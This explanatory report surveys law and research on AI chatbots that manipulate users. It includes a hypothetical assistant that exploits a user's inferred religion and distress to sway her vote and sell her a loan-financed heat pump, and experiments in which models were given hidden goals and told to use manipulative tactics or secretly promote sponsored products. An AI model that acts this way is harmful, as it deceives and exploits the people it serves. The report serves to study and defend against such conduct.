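The Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025. The member states settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that they would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, so the amendments are not yet law.

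The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, it would apply only if the company doesn't aim to process sensitive data but some remains anyway. The exception could protect a developer whose training data happen to mention people's religion, but it shouldn't protect one whose assistant deliberately infers users' religion to persuade them.

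The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22. An early Council draft appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

### Rules for advertisements

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses the sensitive data protected by Article 9 of the GDPR, even if they explicitly consent. Article 28(2) forbids ads based on any profiling that uses a user's personal data when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

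The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Online campaigns may use personal data to target people only if they collected the data from those people and have their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may never use profiling based on sensitive data or target anyone more than a year below voting age.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also covers ordinary sales. It forbids misleading practices, such as hiding a commercial purpose, and aggressive ones, such as exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment. Such practices are illegal if they are likely to change a purchase decision, even without proof of significant harm.

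The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to strengthen consumer law against manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalization. Parliament and the member states would have to adopt it before it became law.

### A worked case: religion, distress and a heat pump

Suppose a woman in Germany asks a general-purpose assistant when Ramadan begins, and later tells it that she has barely slept since her husband left. The assistant infers that she is Muslim and in distress.

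Her city will soon hold a referendum on subsidizing heat pumps. The assistant tells her that Islam asks people to take care of the earth and that voting yes would give her one less thing to worry about. A week later, it urges her to buy a heat pump on a ten-year loan, saying it would give her back some control over her life. She is an adult and never consented to any of this.

| Rule | Political argument | Sales pitch |
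|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Probably doesn't apply: no significant harm | Could apply if it manipulates her into ruinous debt |
| AI Act, vulnerabilities | Probably doesn't apply, for the same reason | Probably doesn't apply: distress is not a listed vulnerability |
| GDPR, sensitive data | Applies to religion, and to distress if it reveals her health | Same |
| GDPR, right to object | Depends on the legal basis | She can stop direct marketing |
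| GDPR, automated decisions | Probably doesn't apply | Could apply if software alone decides on the loan |
| Digital Services Act, profiled ads | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| Political advertising regulation | Applies if a campaign is behind it | Doesn't apply |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Doesn't apply | Applies if it hides a commercial purpose or exploits her distress |

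The GDPR is the clearest obstacle. The company needed the woman's explicit consent to infer and use her religion, and would have needed it even if she had only been asking about Ramadan for a friend. She wrote in a private chat, so the company can't rely on the exception for facts that people have manifestly made public.

Her distress is harder to classify. Months of insomnia may reveal something about her mental health and so count as health data, but an ordinary bad mood may not. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't cover a chatbot that reads typed words, because they apply only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data. They could cover a headset that reads someone's pulse, but the Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education.

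Being Muslim in Germany could count as a specific social situation under the AI Act's second ban, which covers exploiting vulnerabilities. But appealing to a Muslim voter's religious duty to win her support for a subsidy doesn't necessarily exploit a vulnerability, and voting for the subsidy is unlikely to cause her significant harm. The ban wouldn't cover the same appeal to a Christian in a mostly Christian town, although the GDPR protects data about both people's religion equally.

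Consumer law covers sales pitches better than the AI Act does. A company that hides its commission from a customer is probably misleading her. If it knows that a separation has impaired her judgment and uses this to sell her a loan, the practice may count as aggressive, even if the loan doesn't ruin her.

### Why a chatbot's reply may not be an advertisement

The Digital Services Act defines an advertisement as information that promotes someone's message and that an online platform presents because it was paid specifically to promote it. If an assistant argues for a subsidy and nobody paid its developer to favor that subsidy, the argument is not an ad under this definition, even if the assistant carefully tailored it to the user.

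Article 26(3) might not cover the sales pitch even if a manufacturer had paid for it. Articles 26 and 28 apply only to online platforms, which store information for their users and disseminate it to the public, and a private reply to one person doesn't obviously fit that definition. Regulators could treat an assistant with web search as a search engine, but neither article covers search engines.

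The political advertising regulation is broader and doesn't require a platform. It covers messages that are by or for political actors, or that are designed to influence a vote, if they are normally provided for payment, through in-house activities or as part of a campaign. If the "yes" campaign ran the chatbot, the referendum argument would probably count, and using the woman's religion would be illegal. If the developer's model favored the subsidy because of its training, it would be much harder to call the reply advertising.

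Even for a campaign, it is unclear whether the regulation's definition of targeting covers a chatbot that talks to every voter and uses their data only to decide what to say. The regulation defines targeting as addressing an ad only to certain people on the basis of their data. Each voter would receive a message that nobody else does, which is arguably targeting, but the rules were written with campaigns choosing audiences in mind.

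### The United States

The United States has no general federal law against manipulation by AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. This could cover a hidden commission or a pitch that exploits distress, but not the argument about the referendum. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots.

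State laws cover particular kinds of chatbot or conduct:

- California has since 2019 forbidden the use of a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Disclosing that it is a bot is enough to comply.
- A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users the operator knows are minors must get a reminder at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI.
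- Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots forbids suppliers to use what a user writes to choose a product to advertise or to customize how an ad is presented.
- Texas has since January 2026 banned AI systems that are intentionally designed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

Utah's law comes closest to banning the sales pitch in the worked case, but it wouldn't cover a general-purpose assistant.

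Privacy laws add some protection. In California, personal information includes the inferences a business draws about someone to build a profile, and the state's attorney general said in 2022 that people can ask to see those inferences. Californians can also limit how businesses use sensitive data such as religion, while states including Virginia and Colorado require businesses to get consent before using it. Many of these laws exempt nonprofit organizations, so they may not apply to a campaign.

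The First Amendment's protection of free speech makes it difficult for US law to forbid much more. Courts rarely uphold laws that restrict political speech because of its content, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that even false statements have some protection. Misleading commercial speech has none, so a state could ban a deceptive sales pitch much more easily than a deceptive political argument.

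The Court has also considered a kind of personalized persuasion in which drug companies used doctors' prescribing records to decide whom to visit and how to pitch their products. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling these records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down the law 6–3 because it singled out marketers and their message. A law against tailoring political arguments would face an even harder test, while a general privacy law that covers all uses of sensitive data has a better chance of being upheld.

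Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, ruling early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not yet willing to accept that Character.AI's output was speech. A campaign could also argue that the speech is its own and the chatbot only delivers it, as a printing press would.

### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates personalization and emotional influence more directly. Its 2021 personal information law requires separate consent to process sensitive data, including data about religious belief. Companies that use automated decisions for marketing must also offer an option that doesn't rely on personal characteristics. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also let users delete the labels a service has attached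 to them.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally. The draft would forbid providers from using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, or making psychological control or dependence a design goal. It would also require them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These provisions come closer than the EU's to covering a familiar assistant that exploits a user's trust. But China's generative AI rules require output to uphold "core socialist values", so the state isn't protecting people from political persuasion in general.

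The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans. It kept the GDPR's rules on sensitive data after leaving the EU. Its data regulator treats political messages as direct marketing, which gives voters a clear right to stop them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions but kept tighter limits for those based on sensitive data. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, and since April 2025 the competition authority has been able to fine companies that use them up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

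### What companies promise

AI companies' own rules are in some ways stricter than the law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban political campaigning, lobbying, manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, allowed general political persuasion in 2025 but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. Anthropic banned all campaign content until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.

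These policies would forbid much of what happened in the worked case if a customer had set it up. But a company can change its policies at any time, and they don't bind people who run open-weight models on their own computers. A manipulated user usually can't enforce the policies, though the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards before a model's release. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through the Model Spec, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its own framework, for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs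 and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess four risks. One is harmful manipulation, and the code mentions personalized targeting as one means of manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. OpenAI therefore has to assess harmful manipulation, even though it removed that risk from its own framework.

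### Google DeepMind's tests for harmful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a national policy, divided a hypothetical $1,000 or similar sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two dietary supplements. The funds and supplements were invented.

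The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the first, they gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics, and told it not to deceive people or make up information. In the third, people read cards that favored one side instead of talking to Gemini. Conversations lasted at least five turns.

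Afterward, people gave their views again and had a chance to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They learned only at the end that the petitions, donations and investments weren't real.

A language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal.

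| Topic | Result |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of Gemini changed views and won more petition signatures than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two |
| Finance | Both versions changed views and attracted more of people's bonus money than the cards did; manipulation helped only in strengthening views people already leaned toward |
| Health | With instructions to manipulate, Gemini reversed more people's preferences than the cards did; without them, it was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences |

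On public policy, using manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies made no detectable difference to the outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views and behavior, and attacks on other groups with more change in people's views. The results for these specific tactics are only correlations. For example, Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

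The comparison with the cards doesn't show that manipulation works, because people can also be persuaded honestly in a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. The measure is coarse, since someone who moves from 49 to 51 on a 100-point scale counts as having reversed their view.

Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that results from one country hold in another. The weaker results for health may be partly due to the cards, which presented their claims as reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive.

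For ethical reasons, the researchers couldn't cause the significant harm required for the AI Act's ban to apply. They also left highly personalized manipulation to future work, so the tests don't show whether Gemini would manipulate people more effectively if it had a profile of them. A further study could give Gemini a true profile, a false one or none, with the same hidden goal each time.

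## Which defenses work?

Telling people that a chatbot has been told to change their minds can cut its effect on their political views by up to about half. Telling them only that it is an AI makes no measurable difference. Hiding personal data from the chatbot removes only about 5 percent of its effect in political conversations, though it may help more with decisions that depend on personal circumstances.

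### How much withholding data can achieve

If a chatbot moves people E points without a profile and g points more with one, hiding all personal data removes this share of its effect:

g / (E + g)

In the UK political trial, the generic effect was 8.5 points and personalization added 0.43 points, so personalization accounted for 4.8 percent of the total effect, or 2.5 to 7 percent across the 95 percent interval for the added effect. If the generic effect were 10 points, the share would be about 4 percent. A defense that only hides data can't reduce persuasion by much more than this share, because a persuader who knows nothing about someone can still use the generic argument.

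Hiding personal information can reduce persuasion more where tailoring matters more. In the heat-pump example, perfect tailoring moves people 6 points and a generic message moves them 4, so hiding everything removes a third of the effect. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, removing personal circumstances would have cut the share of people who changed their ranking from 59 to 35 percent, or by about two fifths.

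Most people can hide only some of their data, but doing so still makes the persuader's guesses less accurate. In the heat-pump example, lowering accuracy from 75 to 60 percent reduces the effect by 12 percent, from 5 points to 4.4. At the break-even accuracy of 50 percent, a sensible persuader would stop tailoring, so hiding more data would not reduce the effect further.

The easiest defense is to switch off an assistant's memory. This hides earlier conversations from the assistant, but people often explain their situation in the current one. In Google DeepMind's five-day experiment, memory never made people clearly more willing to follow the chatbot's advice, so there is little evidence that switching it off makes them harder to persuade. Switching it off may still limit how much they reveal about themselves, since personal disclosures grew faster with memory on.

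### Rewriting text to hide personal facts

People can also edit their messages to reveal less about themselves. Deleting the facts they state outright isn't enough, because a model can infer traits from what remains, as Zaman and Garimella found with ChatGPT messages. Newer tools therefore check whether a model can still infer the writer's traits from each rewritten message.

*AgentStealth* (2025) describes the basic arrangement, in which one model rewrites the text and an attacker model guesses traits such as age or location from the result. Training tries to make those guesses as inaccurate as possible while keeping the text useful, and a setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight privacy gets. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to rewrite the text, guess the traits, and judge whether the new version is readable and keeps its meaning.

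The rewritten text also has to remain accurate. The instructions in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) let a model change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I" or just "I", but not to "my wife and I".

The facts a persuader can use are often the ones that make an answer useful, so hiding them can make the answer worse. The pensioner could hide his age by writing "I have a limited budget" instead of "I live on a fixed pension", but the chatbot could still argue that a heat pump would lower his bills. If he hid his budget too, it couldn't tell him whether he can afford one. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for ignoring the purpose a personal fact serves in the text, so that they remove details the user needs or leave clues the user doesn't need.

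Showing a model only the relevant facts about a user would preserve useful answers, but it may offer little protection against persuasion. The stock and flood-barrier experiments suggest that those are also the facts that make tailoring persuasive. Hiding irrelevant facts is still worthwhile because it protects privacy.

*Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) notes that the advanced tools rely on either long training or powerful models accessed through an outside service. If they use an outside service, someone who wants to hide a text from one company has to send the original to another.

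Developers usually judge these tools by how often the attacker guesses correctly and how well the text keeps its meaning. Neither measure shows how much less persuasive a chatbot becomes. Researchers could test this by passing the messages of some randomly chosen people through a rewriter before a persuasive chatbot receives them, then comparing the two groups on how far their opinions move and how useful they find the answers.

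### Labels that identify an AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 percent interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

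Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust.

Labeling a chatbot as AI did not measurably reduce its persuasiveness in a live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. The chatbot moved participants 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout. The researchers could rule out a labeling effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

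The likely reason is that people learned nothing new from the label. In every group, 98 or 99 percent knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Labels might matter more on social media, where a reader may not suspect that a comment came from a model.

It isn't clear that knowing they are talking to an AI would protect people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

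Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind. Someone who disagrees with a person may try to win them over, which requires thinking of counterarguments, but there seems little point in trying this with an AI. The GPT-4 debates hinted at the same pattern, but Tomaino and Jung's evidence is stronger because they decided at random what to tell people.

Tormala and Lu similarly found that people are more receptive to messages that oppose their views when told that an AI wrote them (Stanford University, 2025). People think an AI is better informed and less biased than a human, and less intent on persuading them.

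According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, however, Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and belief in the theories fell more among those who thought they were talking to a human. The earlier experiment that presented an AI as a human expert found no clear difference. The effect may depend on the topic, since the earlier experiment was about when to exercise, and few people have much at stake in that.

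Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who learned that advice came from an AI rated its author as less competent but were just as willing to use or share it. Identifying an AI is worth doing for honesty's sake, and the EU now requires it, but it doesn't reliably protect people from being persuaded.

### Warnings that an ad is targeted

People may not know that a message has been tailored to them, so one possible defense is to warn them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested such warnings on 1,767 British participants across three studies. Each participant was clearly high or low in openness and saw 15 political ads from Facebook. Ten of the ads matched the participant's personality, and a warning popped up on five of those, chosen at random. In the last two studies,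 the warning told participants that the ad seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably due to psychological microtargeting.

| Average persuasiveness rating (1 to 5) | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads that did not match the person | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Matched ads with a warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Matched ads without a warning | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

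The warning lowered ratings in all three studies, but only the last result was statistically significant, and only narrowly. The precision-weighted average reduction was about 0.04 points, roughly a quarter of matched ads' advantage.

Carrella and colleagues describe the effect of the warnings as practically equivalent to zero, which is too strong. Their test treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the advantage of matched ads was only 0.15 to 0.21 points. A warning that removed well over half of that advantage could have counted as having no effect. The warnings did clearly fail to eliminate the advantage, so the paper's title is accurate.

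The studies measured only ratings of the ads, so it is harder to say what the results mean for people's opinions. The researchers point out that telling someone an ad suits her personality may even confirm that it is a good fit. She could rate it highly for that reason and still become more suspicious of its claims.

### Stating what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a card that included the AI label and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. This card cut the shift in attitudes from about 13 points to 6.3.

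People who saw this card argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt 5 points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They still wrote slightly more messages than the control group after the two required rounds.

All participants had already heard that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so knowing its general purpose wasn't enough to produce this effect. Learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal may have mattered most, but the card gave all the information at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each part.

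A less specific warning also helps. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people before a conversation that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, may present information selectively, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 then argued about housing or other political issues, usually against the person's own view.

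The main estimate is that warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent interval 37 to 60). However, the average reduction was 2.06 points, and attitudes in the control group moved by 8.42 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.42 figure is very uncertain. Some of the control group's movement may have been extreme ratings drifting back toward the middle, in which case the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion. The safest estimate seems to be a reduction of between a quarter and a half.

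In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take. This reduced attitude change by 3.50 points, compared with 3.23 for the general warning alone. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the similarity is encouraging because a school or a browser could give the general warning without the operator's help. A card that quotes a chatbot's instructions depends on the operator to be honest about them.

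The main risk of warnings is that they make people resist good arguments too. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in AI, but that doesn't show that people became better at telling sound arguments from misleading ones. The follow-up experiments on conspiracy theories were too small to settle whether warnings also interfere with debunking.

Warnings may also work less well for purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help and designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books without telling participants, 61.2 percent of people chose one. When they warned participants about the promotion and labeled the sponsored books, 55.5 percent did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the warning and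 labels would remove at most about 30 percent of the chatbot's effect above the 20 percent expected by chance.

Readers may have little reason to resist a sponsored book recommendation, since a promoted novel can be as good as any other and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. In politics, people have more reason to hold back when they learn that they have been given only one side. The chatbot's influence was also hard to notice without a label. When it was instructed to promote books subtly, it persuaded fewer people (40.7 percent), but only 14.6 percent reported noticing any bias.

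### Practicing resistance in advance

A warning can prepare people for an argument they haven't heard yet. Inoculation also gives them practice in resisting it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that the psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination, on the idea that meeting a weakened argument helps people build defenses against a stronger one.

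Someone first warns the pensioner that a chatbot may use his tight budget to persuade him. He then sees a weak version of the argument, such as a claim that every heat pump pays for itself within a year, and works out what is wrong with it. Later, when a chatbot says a heat pump will lower his bills, he may think to ask about installation costs and electricity prices.

A short exercise can also help people notice when an ad targets them. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, used the beauty ads for introverts and extraverts from the 2017 Facebook experiments. Women who first took a short extraversion test and learned their score identified ads aimed at their own personality with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for women who had taken an unrelated test.

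In a second experiment, reading a description of extraversion didn't improve accuracy, but taking the test without seeing the score did. People who took the test were 83 percent accurate, compared with 72 percent for those who only read the description.

The 90 percent figure probably overstates the skill people gained. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues told women whether they were introverts or extraverts, then scored their answers against that same classification. Every ad targeted one type or the other, so the women never had to tell a targeted ad from a generic one. More importantly, the study measured detection, not persuasion, and someone can recognize an ad aimed at her and still buy the product.

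*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game as a defense against chatbots that had a user profile. Players take the role of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and choose the replies that a reward system scores highest. They also write persuasive messages and learn how models use emotion and personal details. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

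In a test of the game, 274 people talked to a chatbot that tailored its replies to their demographics. It asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no good reason, or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower for people who had played the game first than for the control group (odds ratio 0.58, 95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.96). If the chatbot had persuaded half the control group, it would have persuaded about 37 percent of the players.

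The game's effect only just reached significance (P = 0.045), and participants talked to the chatbot right after playing, so the experiment doesn't show how long the protection lasts. Every participant faced a tailored chatbot, so it also can't show whether the game helped against tailoring in particular. The game may have helped because it was a long and enjoyable warning.

### Warnings during the conversation

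Unlike an advance warning, a monitoring tool can respond to what the chatbot has just written. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that puts a tag under each manipulative reply. Opening the tag highlights the wording, names the tactic and explains the hidden aim it could serve. In an experiment with 488 people seeking advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective, those who used the interface shifted their beliefs 78 percent less than those who didn't. They also rated the advice as more biased and the model as less ethical and reliable.

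This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the conditions favored the tool. The model was manipulative, so distrust was always the right response. A fair test would also include honest advice, to show whether people still take it when the tool is wrong. The researchers had also given the model its objective, while a tool in ordinary use might have to infer an unfamiliar chatbot's objective.

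*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that runs separately from the chatbot and looks for tactics such as flattery and favoritism toward a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics. They followed 71.7 percent of the chatbot's slanted recommendations without the tool, and 53.7 percent when the tool showed brief warnings as a tactic appeared.

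Explaining the tactics beforehand didn't clearly help in either version, and neither did live warnings that required a written response. But with about 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to establish that these versions are worse than the simple live warning.

People in all groups rarely flagged manipulative replies, and 80 percent never flagged one. The live warnings reduced compliance but did not increase flagging. Together with the results of the training on targeted ads, this suggests that researchers should measure influence directly instead of inferring it from detection, because people may resist a tactic they can't identify or go along with one they have spotted.

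Neither tool shows how a reply uses personal data. Rahman and colleagues propose making this visible and letting users control it, while Wei and colleagues want chatbots that read bodily signals to offer a mode that actually doesn't use them. The pensioner could see a note that the chatbot discussed bills because he had mentioned his pension, with a button to show the reply he would have received otherwise. He could then compare the two replies to see what had been left out.

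The details would need to be easy to reach. An early version of the tagging interface had examples of how a model without the hidden aim might have answered, but people seldom used the side panel that contained them. Awareness may not be enough, since people in the stock-ranking and heart-rate studies still moved toward the model's position when they knew it was using information about them.

Such a display would be hard to test in political conversations, because researchers would need about 170,000 people in each of four groups (tailored or generic, with or without the display) to detect whether it halves a personalization gain of 0.43 points. Testing it on investment advice would be more practical because tailoring had a much larger effect there.

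### Asking for the other side

Someone who suspects that a chatbot's argument is one-sided can ask another model for the best case against it. This works even if the chatbot's operator is dishonest, and the person doesn't need to identify any persuasion tactic.

There is some evidence that a second conversation can undo the first. In the experiment where an AI argued for conspiracy theories, a later corrective conversation reversed the beliefs the AI had created. But the researchers provided the correction, whereas people who find an argument convincing may see no reason to look for another. The second model is also trying to persuade, and on a question without a factual answer, whichever model speaks last could have an unfair advantage. Users might avoid this by asking one model for both sides' arguments at once, before reading either, which would be easy to test.

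### Ranking the defenses

The table puts the defenses in order of how strong the evidence is that they protect people's attitudes or choices.

| Defense | Effect on attitudes or choices | Effect on ratings or awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Stating that the chatbot aims to persuade | Attitudes move a quarter to a half less in politics; no clear effect on book choices | People find it colder and more manipulative |
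| Warnings during the conversation | 78% less belief shift in one experiment; 18 points less compliance in a small one | People trust a manipulative model less |
| Playing the training game | 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot | No clear extra loss of trust in AI |
| A corrective conversation | Reversed new conspiracy beliefs | Not a test of ratings |
| Withholding personal data | At most about 5% less effect in politics, perhaps far more elsewhere | Unknown |
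| Warning that an ad is targeted | Unknown | Slightly lower ratings of the ad |
| Learning to spot targeted ads | Unknown | Much better detection |
| Labeling the speaker as an AI | No clear protection, and possibly the reverse | Sometimes lower ratings of the source |

Statements of intent rank first because three fairly large experiments, by two separate teams, found that they reduce political persuasion. Live warnings might work better, but there is less evidence for them. The main uncertainty for both is how people respond after seeing them many times, since these experiments covered single sessions and people tend to ignore familiar messages.
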